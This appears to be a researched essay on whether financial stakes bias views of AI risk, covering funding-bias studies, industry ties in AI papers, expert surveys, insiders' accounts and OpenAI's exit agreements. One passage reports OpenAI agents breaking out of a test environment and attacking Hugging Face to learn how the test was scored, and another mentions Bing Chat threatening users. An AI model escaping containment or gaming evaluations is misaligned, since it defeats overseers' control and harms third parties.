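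A funder can choose research questions whose true answers suit it, as the tobacco companies did in the 1950s when they paid for research on subjects other than smoking. Three tobacco companies set up the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, and Bero found that 70 per cent of its peer-reviewed projects were about pollutants other than tobacco smoke.

In drug research, the choice of comparison can affect which drug looks better. A company can test its drug against a placebo instead of the best existing treatment, or against a rival at a dose too low to work well or high enough to cause side effects. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, and found that 90 per cent of the company-sponsored ones favoured the sponsor's drug. Different companies' trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions. They can't all have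 been right about which drug was better, though each may have reported its own data correctly.

Funders can also leave unwelcome results unpublished. Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator with the versions published in journals. The regulator judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. The other 36 included 22 that were never published and 11 that were published as positive. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of trials had succeeded, when the regulator's figure was 51 per cent. Scientists at a Philip Morris laboratory in Germany found that smoke drifting from a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. Bero reported that the company did not publish those studies, but that the laboratory did publish one suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea.

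Choosing which researchers to fund may be the hardest form of funding bias to detect. Suppose 70 out of 100 scientists think a product is harmful and 30 doubt it. The manufacturer gives grants to 20 of the doubters, and public funds support the other 80 scientists. If everyone reports what they already believed, all the sponsored scientists will report no harm, compared with 12.5 per cent of the rest. That is close to the gap that Barnes and Bero measured, though nobody in this example has changed their mind. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner showed with a 2017 model that such grants can shift a field over time, because the favoured scientists publish more and train more students.

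All these routes harm the public, who hear more of one side's evidence than they otherwise would. But because of them, comparing research by funder cannot show whether the money changed researchers' beliefs or attracted researchers who already held them, even when the gap in conclusions is as wide as it was for passive smoking.

### Company ties in AI research

Researchers have also counted company ties in AI papers, but they have mostly not compared the papers' conclusions by those ties, as Barnes and Bero did. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. The share with both university and company authors rose by about 3.6 percentage points a year. Among papers by academics alone, 15 to 20 per cent named a company in the acknowledgements.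 This doesn't measure funding precisely, because the search could not distinguish a large grant from thanks to a friend at Google. Only three of the 10,772 papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

Language technology, the field that produced chatbots, has similar ties to industry. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers and found that 28 per cent had at least one author affiliated with a company. In 2024 the share was more than a third. They counted every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected the work. They also noted that the field's main professional body did not require authors to declare such conflicts.

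Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, read 100 papers from one 2022 conference and found that 44 had company authors and 87 used a pre-trained model. Companies make nearly all such models, so an academic with no company money may still depend on a company's product. Authors made their code public for 94 per cent of the academic papers but 75 per cent of those with company authors, which makes company work harder to check. Aitken and colleagues said that these findings do not prove that industry controls the field.

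The counts also depend heavily on the method. Aitken and colleagues cited an estimate that 13 per cent of the field's papers in 2022 had company ties, while Bosten and Kleinberg estimated 36 per cent. Both figures are based on largely the same archive, so the difference probably reflects how each team identified a company.

None of these three studies links authors' affiliations to their conclusions about AI risk. Hagendorff and Meding came nearest. They counted words related to social impact and found that company papers used them at least as often as academic papers did, but an author can mention safety to dismiss it. Bosten and Kleinberg left for future work the question of whether company authors present their findings differently. The studies show that conflicts of interest are common in AI research and that authors rarely declare them, but not that these conflicts bias anyone's conclusions.

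*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), a study of a neighbouring field, found that half of the social media research in top journals has ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most authors don't disclose them. Undisclosed ties are also common among the reviewers and editors who decide what to publish. Researchers with ties tend to study topics other than the effects of platform-wide features. Incentives could influence the choice of question in this way without changing what researchers believe.

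### A policy paper and its missing affiliations

In 2024 seventeen authors, most of them academics, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should hold evidence of a risk to a high standard before adopting rules that commit them heavily. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, objected that five of the seventeen had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies, such as World Labs and Databricks, that future AI rules might affect.

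In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had "unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation" and that the views were personal. The note did not name the companies. Casper and colleagues considered this inadequate because a policymaker might read the article very differently if she knew who had a stake in it.

The criticism of the disclosure is sound, and the authors could easily have met it by listing the companies. It is weaker as evidence that company ties produced the argument. Twelve authors who drew no such criticism signed the same text, which also called for incident reporting and for testing AI systems. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who co-founded World Labs, later co-led a 2025 report to California's governor that recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. Casper and colleagues called the ties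 "conveniently hidden", which suggests a motive, but most of these roles were easy to look up.

Casper and colleagues also make a broader argument that holds whatever anyone's motives. Companies produce much of the evidence about AI and decide what to release, so requiring strong evidence before regulating gives those companies influence over when regulation can begin. Robert Kehoe's laboratory gave the makers of leaded petrol a similar advantage. As an example from AI, Casper and colleagues cited Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

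Companies can also object to a paper before it is published. In 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees. She said Google fired her over the dispute, while Google said she had resigned. The paper was published the next year, but outsiders rarely hear about papers that researchers agree to withdraw.

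### What a comparison for AI risk would need

To repeat Barnes and Bero's work for AI, researchers would need many studies of one question about risk, such as whether chatbots help untrained people make biological weapons. They would also need to classify the funders, which is harder than it was for tobacco. An independent tester may rely on a company for early access to its newest model and lose that access after a harsh report. Some charitable funders also have known views on AI risk. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, pays for much of the research on AI dangers because its leaders think those dangers are serious. But its main donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic, so its grants are hard to classify.

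Bosten and Kleinberg suggested dealing with selection by comparing the same researchers' papers from before and after they join a company. Colleagues who stayed at universities could serve as a control group. But a company can decide which of its staff's papers to publish, so a researcher's later work might show only what her employer allowed her to say. To learn whether her opinion had changed as well, someone would have to ask her in confidence.

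## What AI builders and investors say about risk

Several teams have asked AI researchers in confidence how likely a catastrophe is, but they have rarely compared people who work for AI companies with people who don't. The most detailed comparison by profession comes from a podcast, whose guests knew their answers would be public.

### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 participants in the first round, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The latest round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

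One survey question asks how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question in 2023, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. In the latest round, 1,489 people answered, with a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent, according to a Czech report, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* adds that a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more.

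The wording of the question seems to matter little. In 2023 researchers answered four versions between them, and the median answer was 5 per cent for three versions and 10 per cent for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 38 to 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the version, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

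Who replied matters more. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for the latest round did. In 2023 most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but nobody can check whether worried people were keener to answer than their colleagues. If the nine-tenths who did not reply to the latest survey would have given an average estimate of 5 per cent, the average for everyone would be about 6 per cent instead of 18. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of about 50 per cent before the event began, which shows how far self-selection can push a result. AI Impacts also has funders who worry about AI, including Coefficient Giving. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* challenged the 2023 round.

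AI Impacts' headline figures combine company and university researchers, and its summary of the latest round does not report the two groups separately. Other surveys include too few company staff to compare the groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, of whom 102 worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies. A rough calculation suggests that, if answers vary as widely as they do in AI Impacts' survey, researchers would need about 300 people from each group to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between them.

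The Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts in 2024 and compared their answers by employer, but it asked about trust rather than catastrophe. About 60 per cent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with about 40 per cent of those at private companies. The gap could arise because incentives shape what company employees believe, because people who trust AI companies are more likely to join them, or because employees learn things on the job that increase their confidence.

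Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that those who knew least about AI safety worried least about catastrophe. This supports Yampolskiy's point that many doubters haven't read the arguments. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the worry may have come before the knowledge.

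For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, including seven at frontier AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI could improve itself at an explosive rate. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

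A survey that asks only for the overall chance of catastrophe could miss a bias about how dangerous AI is. In an invented example, a professor sees a 40 per cent chance that AI will become extremely powerful, and a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. An engineer at an AI company puts those chances at 80 and 12.5 per cent. Both would give an overall chance of 10 per cent, although the engineer thinks extremely powerful AI is half as dangerous as the professor does. To detect the bias, a survey would have to ask for the two chances separately.

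### Guests on Lex Fridman's podcast

Lex Fridman, an American AI researcher, hosts a podcast of long interviews with scientists, company founders and investors. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects from episodes released between 2018 and March 2026. Of the 209 conclusions about extinction risk, the models classed 87 as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral.

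The study's appendix tests whether a guest's profession predicts these labels, across all topics at once. Because one conclusion can concern up to three topics, the test covers 3,215 pairings of a conclusion with a topic. Only 209 of them, about 6.5 per cent, concern extinction. The rest range from jobs and education to privacy and weapons. The same conclusion can count as optimistic on one topic and pessimistic on another. For example, the roboticist Sergey Levine argued that today's danger comes from unreliable systems and human misuse rather than from AI being too capable, which counted as optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about reliability.

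The test compares each profession with academics. The odds that a business leader from the industry reached an optimistic conclusion rather than a neutral one were about 1.5 times an academic's. Their odds of reaching a pessimistic conclusion rather than a neutral one were about 0.7 times an academic's, though that difference could be due to chance. Technical staff in industry were no more likely than academics to be optimistic rather than neutral, but their odds of being pessimistic rather than neutral were about half as high. The differences between industry and academia grew somewhat when Koçak and colleagues allowed for the topics each group discussed.

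The table converts the main results into percentages for a male guest in an average episode.

| Profession | Optimistic | Neutral | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 29% | 20% | 51% |
| Industry leaders | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Industry technical staff | 39% | 26% | 35% |
| People in both academia and industry | 39% | 25% | 36% |
| Creative and media workers | 25% | 10% | 65% |

Industry leaders on Fridman's show sounded more hopeful about AI than academics did, as the charge predicts. But they were hopeful about many subjects, and a founder who expects AI to improve schools may still fear extinction. The figures also can't show whether working in the industry made guests optimistic or optimists chose to work in it, since Fridman interviewed most guests after they had chosen their careers. Some guests probably also spoke strategically, because customers and investors listen to the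 show. Koçak and colleagues wrote that they "make no claims about why speakers make the arguments they do".

AI models also assigned the optimistic and pessimistic labels. Two models, one made by Anthropic, worked separately, and an OpenAI model made the final decision. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check the labels.

The odds that a guest's conclusion was pessimistic were about 1.5 times as high after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as before. Investment in AI grew enormously over the same years, so if it made guests more hopeful, something else outweighed that effect. The figures combine all professions, so they don't show whether industry guests changed as much as the rest.

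Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about human extinction from AI and looked for the point where each pair first diverged. Two-thirds of these points concerned forecasts or causes, and 19 per cent concerned present or past facts, although such facts made up 39 per cent of the statements in the arguments. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Yampolskiy both regarded extinction as unacceptable. LeCun argued that AI would improve gradually, so engineers could add safeguards as they went, much as they had made jet engines safer over decades. Yampolskiy replied in effect that nobody gets a second chance after extinction, and compared permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine.

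Kunda's account would lead us to expect motivated reasoning particularly in forecasts. Honest disagreement is also concentrated there, so disagreement between the two sides about the future doesn't show that either is biased.

### Builders who give high odds of disaster

Many people with large stakes in AI say publicly that it could be disastrous, which is the main difficulty for the charge that their incentives make them optimistic. In 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. That phrase covers more than extinction, but about three-quarters of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave answers no higher than his. Elon Musk has given figures of 10 to 20 per cent. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told Lex Fridman that the underlying risk was pretty high, though he expected humanity to unite against it.

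Current and former staff say similar things. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

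Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies dangerous AI, published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania reported that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade acknowledged that its sample was not representative, because it recruited through its own contacts and safety staff were overrepresented.

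In July 2026, over 1,100 staff at AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic alone had nearly five times as many employees, so most of the industry's staff evidently did not sign. Some may have disagreed, and others may have feared for their jobs or not seen the letter. But the signatures show that concern about the speed of AI development extends well beyond a few people who have resigned.

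Anyone who argues that a financial stake leads people to rate the risk low must explain why so many insiders rate it high. There are three possible explanations, and each leads to different predictions.

### Warnings as advertising

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom and promises of utopia both exaggerate what AI can do. On this view, a warning that AI could end the world helps sell it. An early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but at first declined to release in full because people might misuse it. The decision drew far more press coverage than a research model usually gets. OpenAI released the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

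The evidence so far suggests that AI staff don't sound calmer in private than in public, which counts against the view that their warnings are advertising. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews researchers at frontier AI companies off the record, told Qureshi that most of the people she knows in the industry expect mass job losses within a few years. According to the account of the interview, some researchers even see a chance that their technology will kill everyone. Sun's sample includes friends and acquaintances, and people may also exaggerate to a journalist in private, but they gain no publicity by doing so.

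Advertising should make a product more attractive, but fear of AI has led to protests against the industry and calls for regulation, and someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Sun attributes the backlash mainly to distrust of concentrated corporate power, so warnings about extinction may have contributed little to it. The warnings may still impress investors, even if they frighten other people.

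Sun said that her editors almost always ask whether claims about AI's abilities are "just marketing". She checks with academics, policymakers from both parties and independent experts, and if they agree with the companies, she concludes the claim is probably not hype. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Her admission doesn't show whether she is right, but one more warning from her would barely affect sales.

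### Trust in one's own company

A second reply is that the warnings are sincere but executives are biased toward optimism about their own companies. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, mocked this attitude in 2025, saying that Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, so Huang gains if many companies build AI.

If financial incentives shape what leaders say about risk, we would expect them to favour slowing down together and resist stopping alone. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and Altman agreed with him. Smartmania reported that Irving told Reuters this was not enough, because companies overstate how much the problem depends on coordination and could simply stop by themselves. But someone with no shares could also prefer a joint slowdown, since a company that stops alone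 may only hand the lead to a less careful rival.

Researchers could test for this bias without knowing how dangerous AI is. Suppose five companies build the most powerful systems, and researchers ask each company's staff how likely it is that, if one of the five causes a catastrophe, it will be their own employer. The true chances must add up to 100 per cent. If staff at every company say 10 per cent, the answers add up to only 50 per cent, so staff at one or more companies must be too trusting of their employer. The result would not show whether money was the cause, because Van den Steen's model predicts the same pattern among people who joined the company they thought most careful.

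### Sincere belief despite the incentive

Perhaps builders who estimate a high risk mean what they say, and owning shares has not changed their view. If so, they should give the same estimate in public and in confidence, and their estimates should not fall as their holdings grow. Sun's interviews fit the first prediction, but nobody has published the repeated confidential surveys needed to test the second.

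Even a high estimate of AI risk may be lower than it would be if the person giving it had no stake in AI. The median in AI Impacts' survey can't show what Amodei would think without a stake, because he has seen systems that most respondents haven't. A stake may also affect people's decisions more than their beliefs, as in Grace's example of someone who knows the risk and releases the model anyway. Public warnings from company leaders therefore show only that money doesn't make every builder dismiss the danger.

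### What investors argue

AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish papers, so its results don't cover investors, whose views are known mainly from their public statements. The best-known is *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay by Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many AI companies. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, and that it has no evolved drive to survive that might lead it to kill anyone. He expected AI to improve medicine, education and science, and thought the greater danger was that China would dominate it.

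Andreessen also accused his opponents of a conflict of interest. He compared them to the "Baptists and bootleggers" who supported the American ban on alcohol, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because they profited from illegal sales. In his view, AI's bootleggers were chief executives who wanted rules that would protect them from new competitors, and people whose salaries or grants depended on spreading alarm. Andreessen has a conflict of interest too, since his firm would lose money if new rules slowed down the companies it invests in.

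On Fridman's podcast that month he made an argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. As Koçak and colleagues summarise it, predictions of AI catastrophe can't be tested, and they are self-contradictory because they involve a machine clever enough to destroy the world yet foolish enough to follow a bad instruction blindly. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, made the first point too, telling Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. She now works at the AI Now Institute, a prominent critic of AI companies. Since people on opposite sides of the industry make this point, a financial stake can't be the only reason to believe it.

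The argument is also weaker than it was in 2023, because one part of the feared sequence, AI systems escaping containment, can now be tested. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. The attack was far from an extinction event, and Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University told Scripps News that making a deadly virus involves many delicate physical steps that would probably go wrong.

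Investors have since spent heavily on politics. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour a single national law on AI and opposes those who want strict state laws. Its organisers argue that fifty different sets of rules would burden small companies most, eliminate American jobs and help China catch up. People with no AI shares argue the same, and a small company would struggle to comply with fifty laws.

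In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would suit it. Anthropic replied that it had backed exemptions for smaller companies. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Companies and investors with large stakes in AI have therefore funded both sides of the argument, and critics can attribute either position to financial motives.

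Political donations are weaker evidence of what investors believe about AI risk than they seem. Suppose an investor holds $10 billion of AI shares and expects a strict law to cut their value by 5 per cent, or $500 million. If a $25 million campaign lowers the chance of that law by 10 percentage points, it saves her $50 million on average, twice what it cost. This calculation leaves out her own safety. If she thought the law would greatly reduce her family's chance of dying in a catastrophe, a net gain of $25 million would be a poor reason to oppose it. Her donation therefore suggests that she doesn't expect the law to protect her much. That could be because she thinks AI is safe, or because she thinks it is dangerous but the law wouldn't help.

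## What people who joined, stayed or left say about their motives

Insiders sometimes explain publicly why they joined, stayed at or left a frontier AI company. Their accounts can reveal motives that no survey would have found, but they can't show how common those motives are. Most AI staff never do this, and for years OpenAI asked departing employees to sign away their right to criticise it.

### Joining with doubts

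Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, to help Anthropic shape the character of its AI model, Claude. His case is useful because he published his views on AI risk before he had a stake. In 2021 he estimated about a 5 per cent chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and he later raised this to more than 10 per cent.

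When he announced the move, he wrote that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. He already owned other shares that tend to rise and fall with the AI industry. He accepted that his incentives might still distort his judgment.

A commenter asked why Carlsmith would take equity in Anthropic at all, arguing that someone hired to assess Claude should make sure he wouldn't lose a fortune by concluding that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He said it might bias his assessment, or he might judge correctly that Anthropic should stop and still prefer the outcome that made him richer. He thought refusing the shares would largely solve this, although an employee on a cash salary can also be afraid to make trouble.

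He decided to accept the equity for now. He could give much of it away, and he also wanted security and the freedom to fund his own projects and perhaps raise children. He said he would give up the shares if his role or his view of the drawbacks changed.

His account supports self-selection, but he was worried when he joined, so he probably made the workforce slightly less optimistic. He wrote it at the start of the job, so it can't show whether the job changed his beliefs. The weak point in his plan is that he will have to decide later whether to give up the shares, and by then he may have spent years holding the stake he fears could bias him. An outsider could at least compare any later risk estimate with those he published before joining.

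Another Anthropic employee in the discussion said that owning equity hardly affected their decisions. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity. They also said they never thought about their shares when they argued internally for something that would cost the company money. A critic replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it, but thought that friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job biased them far more than the shares.

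Moore and colleagues' experiment gives some support to this ranking, since agents on a flat fee also leaned towards their client's side. But those agents greatly underestimated how much their role had influenced them, so people may also be poor judges of which pressure affects them most. Pledging shares to charity only partly removes the conflict, because the donor still wants the shares to be worth as much as possible.

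### Shares as insurance

The journalist Jasmine Sun heard a more self-interested reason for joining in her off-the-record interviews. In June 2026 she told Qureshi, in an interview published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that many young people in Silicon Valley fear a "permanent underclass". They expect that AI will do most work and that only people who own part of the AI will have any economic power, so they look for jobs that come with equity.

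A friend of Sun's, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said about half of her year had decided to graduate early to work at AI companies. Some had chosen dissertation topics that would help them get hired, so the prospect of a job shaped their research before any company paid them. Sun had also seen independent writers and policy advocates leave to join the companies. She called the talk of an underclass partly an edgy joke. Her friends and contacts are not a representative sample.

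These recruits believed AI would be extremely powerful before they held any equity. The more someone expects AI to upend the economy, the more she wants shares in it, so equity attracts people who are already optimistic about what AI can do. This self-selection is weak evidence of whether they think AI is safe, and some of them are plainly frightened of what it will do to other people.

Most of the researchers Sun spoke to gave other reasons for building a technology that worried them. They hoped AI would cure diseases and make goods cheap, and thought this was worth a painful transition. Many also believed that somebody would build superintelligence anyway. In their view, Anthropic's rivals would carry on if it stopped, so a careful person might as well take part and receive the shares. Sun said that if she thought her work had a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody, she probably wouldn't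 do it. People who think as she does tend not to apply, so the companies are left with people who find the reasons for building persuasive.

The belief that somebody else will build the technology anyway is so convenient for people in these jobs that the jobs may well have led them to it. But Sun talked to people who already had the job, and can't tell whether they believed this before they took it.

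### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

A lawsuit by Elon Musk has made some founders' private notes public. Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He later accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of using his support for a charitable project to make themselves rich. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

Brockman testified that his OpenAI stake was worth close to $30 billion and that he had paid nothing for it, Local News Matters reported. In 2017, while the founders were discussing whether to create a for-profit company, Brockman asked in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) dates the entry to August 2018, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) dates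 it to 2017. 2017 is more likely, because Brockman also wrote that this was their only chance to "get out from Elon", and Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

In November 2017 Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He wrote that if they turned it into a b-corp, a type of for-profit company, three months later, "then it was a lie". Two months earlier Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk, had told Musk that Brockman wanted to keep OpenAI's non-profit structure. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that in January 2026 the judge cited both documents when she sent Musk's case to trial.

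Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had knowingly misled him to enrich themselves. Brockman explained his journal entry by saying that a billion dollars would make all the hard work worthwhile. One of Musk's lawyers then asked whether he had given back the $29 billion he held beyond that, and Brockman eventually conceded that he had not. According to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*, he called the entry an expression of frustration and "not a plan". He also pointed out that the non-profit now owns a stake worth up to $200 billion, which it can spend on its mission.

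OpenAI said that Musk was suing to help his own company, xAI. The jury found unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. He complained in Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* that the court had never decided whether the founders enriched themselves improperly, and the verdict did leave that question open.

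The journal is good evidence that a founder was thinking about his own wealth while helping to choose the company's structure. The November note is harder to interpret, because Brockman may have been planning to mislead Musk or may have been reluctant to make a promise he expected to break. If he did mislead Musk, he did so strategically, but about OpenAI's legal form. Brockman did not discuss how dangerous AI was in the entries reporters quoted, so we can't tell from them whether wanting a billion dollars affected his view of the risk.

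The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who testified for Musk, said that the money at stake could make safety secondary for companies racing to build AI. A lawyer asked whether this would also apply to Musk if his car company, Tesla, was trying to build human-level AI, and Russell said it would.

### Why worried people stay

In an online discussion, an OpenAI researcher said that many people who worry about extinction from AI refuse to join the company, and that those who join and care a lot often become very stressed and leave. He said most of those who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. He could think of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such worries, and he described the circumstances as complicated.

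He thought most of the staff who stayed at OpenAI had no strong view on where AI was heading, because they saw it as a job and cared more about their pay, colleagues and families. He compared them with Amazon employees, few of whom have firm opinions on the future of delivery drones. Another commenter objected that Amazon's drones can't kill everyone, and thought it more likely that OpenAI had driven away the people with strong opinions.

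Both could be right. Worried people may exclude themselves without any company policy against them, and managers who sideline them make this more likely. His account is the clearest insider support for self-selection. It also suggests that a good deal of apparent optimism may be indifference, which a survey could miss if it forced everyone to choose a number. But his impressions were of a company that had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, so he can't have known most of his colleagues well.

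Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before he moved to Anthropic, described people at both companies in his resignation thread, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger. He thought those at Anthropic understood it well but believed that no other company would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

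Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. But he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead. If he is right, motivated reasoning may affect how Anthropic's staff judge their rivals more than how they judge AI. Someone who exaggerates her rivals' recklessness can admit that AI might kill everyone and still conclude that she should keep building it.

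Some people who stay are at least as worried as those who leave. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI follow human intentions, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at 70 per cent unless governments regulate more strongly or companies slow down together. Both men stayed in their jobs but did not keep quiet to protect them. Their cases suggest that whether worried people stay or leave often depends on whether they think they can do more good inside.

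### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo had studied AI risk at non-profit organisations before he joined OpenAI in 2022. He resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked him, like other departing employees, to sign an agreement never to disparage it. If he refused, he could lose equity that had already vested.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, though he risked losing his vested shares. He told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that the shares were worth about $1.7 million, and he had earlier estimated that they made up at least 85 per cent of what his family owned. He also told Roose that he saw a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

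In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that the terms barred leavers for life from criticising OpenAI, and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause on vested equity, had not known about it, and had never used it to take anyone's shares. Piper then published company documents that contained such a clause and his signature. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their promises not to criticise it, and said it would drop that requirement from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept the shares he had been prepared to lose.

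OpenAI's exit agreements are direct evidence of strategic silence, in which people keep their worries to themselves because speaking would cost them money. An engineer's warning usually has little effect on the value of her own shares, but under OpenAI's terms a single critical remark could cost her all her vested equity. Before May 2024, outsiders could therefore infer almost nothing about what former OpenAI staff thought from their lack of criticism. Nobody knows how many of them had complaints, because some would have signed without having any.

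Kokotajlo's case suggests that a large stake doesn't always produce optimism. He had owned shares for up to two years but thought disaster was more likely than not. The shares could still have lowered his estimate of the risk, which might have been 80 per cent without them.

### Coxon's two months

Coxon's concern also began long before he had shares. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger of machines more capable than people, while he was at school. He still joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text and images. A friend argued that this work could be dangerous for the world, but Coxon did not change course. He assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if necessary.

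He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He resigned in September after four months there, a week after switching to safety research. If his equity was typical for people hired that year and was due to vest evenly over four years, the part due two months later would have been worth roughly $0.9 million to $1.8 million at the November listing price. He said the money had barely affected his decision. He may have found it easier to give up because he still owned shares in OpenAI, whereas Kokotajlo was risking most of what he had.

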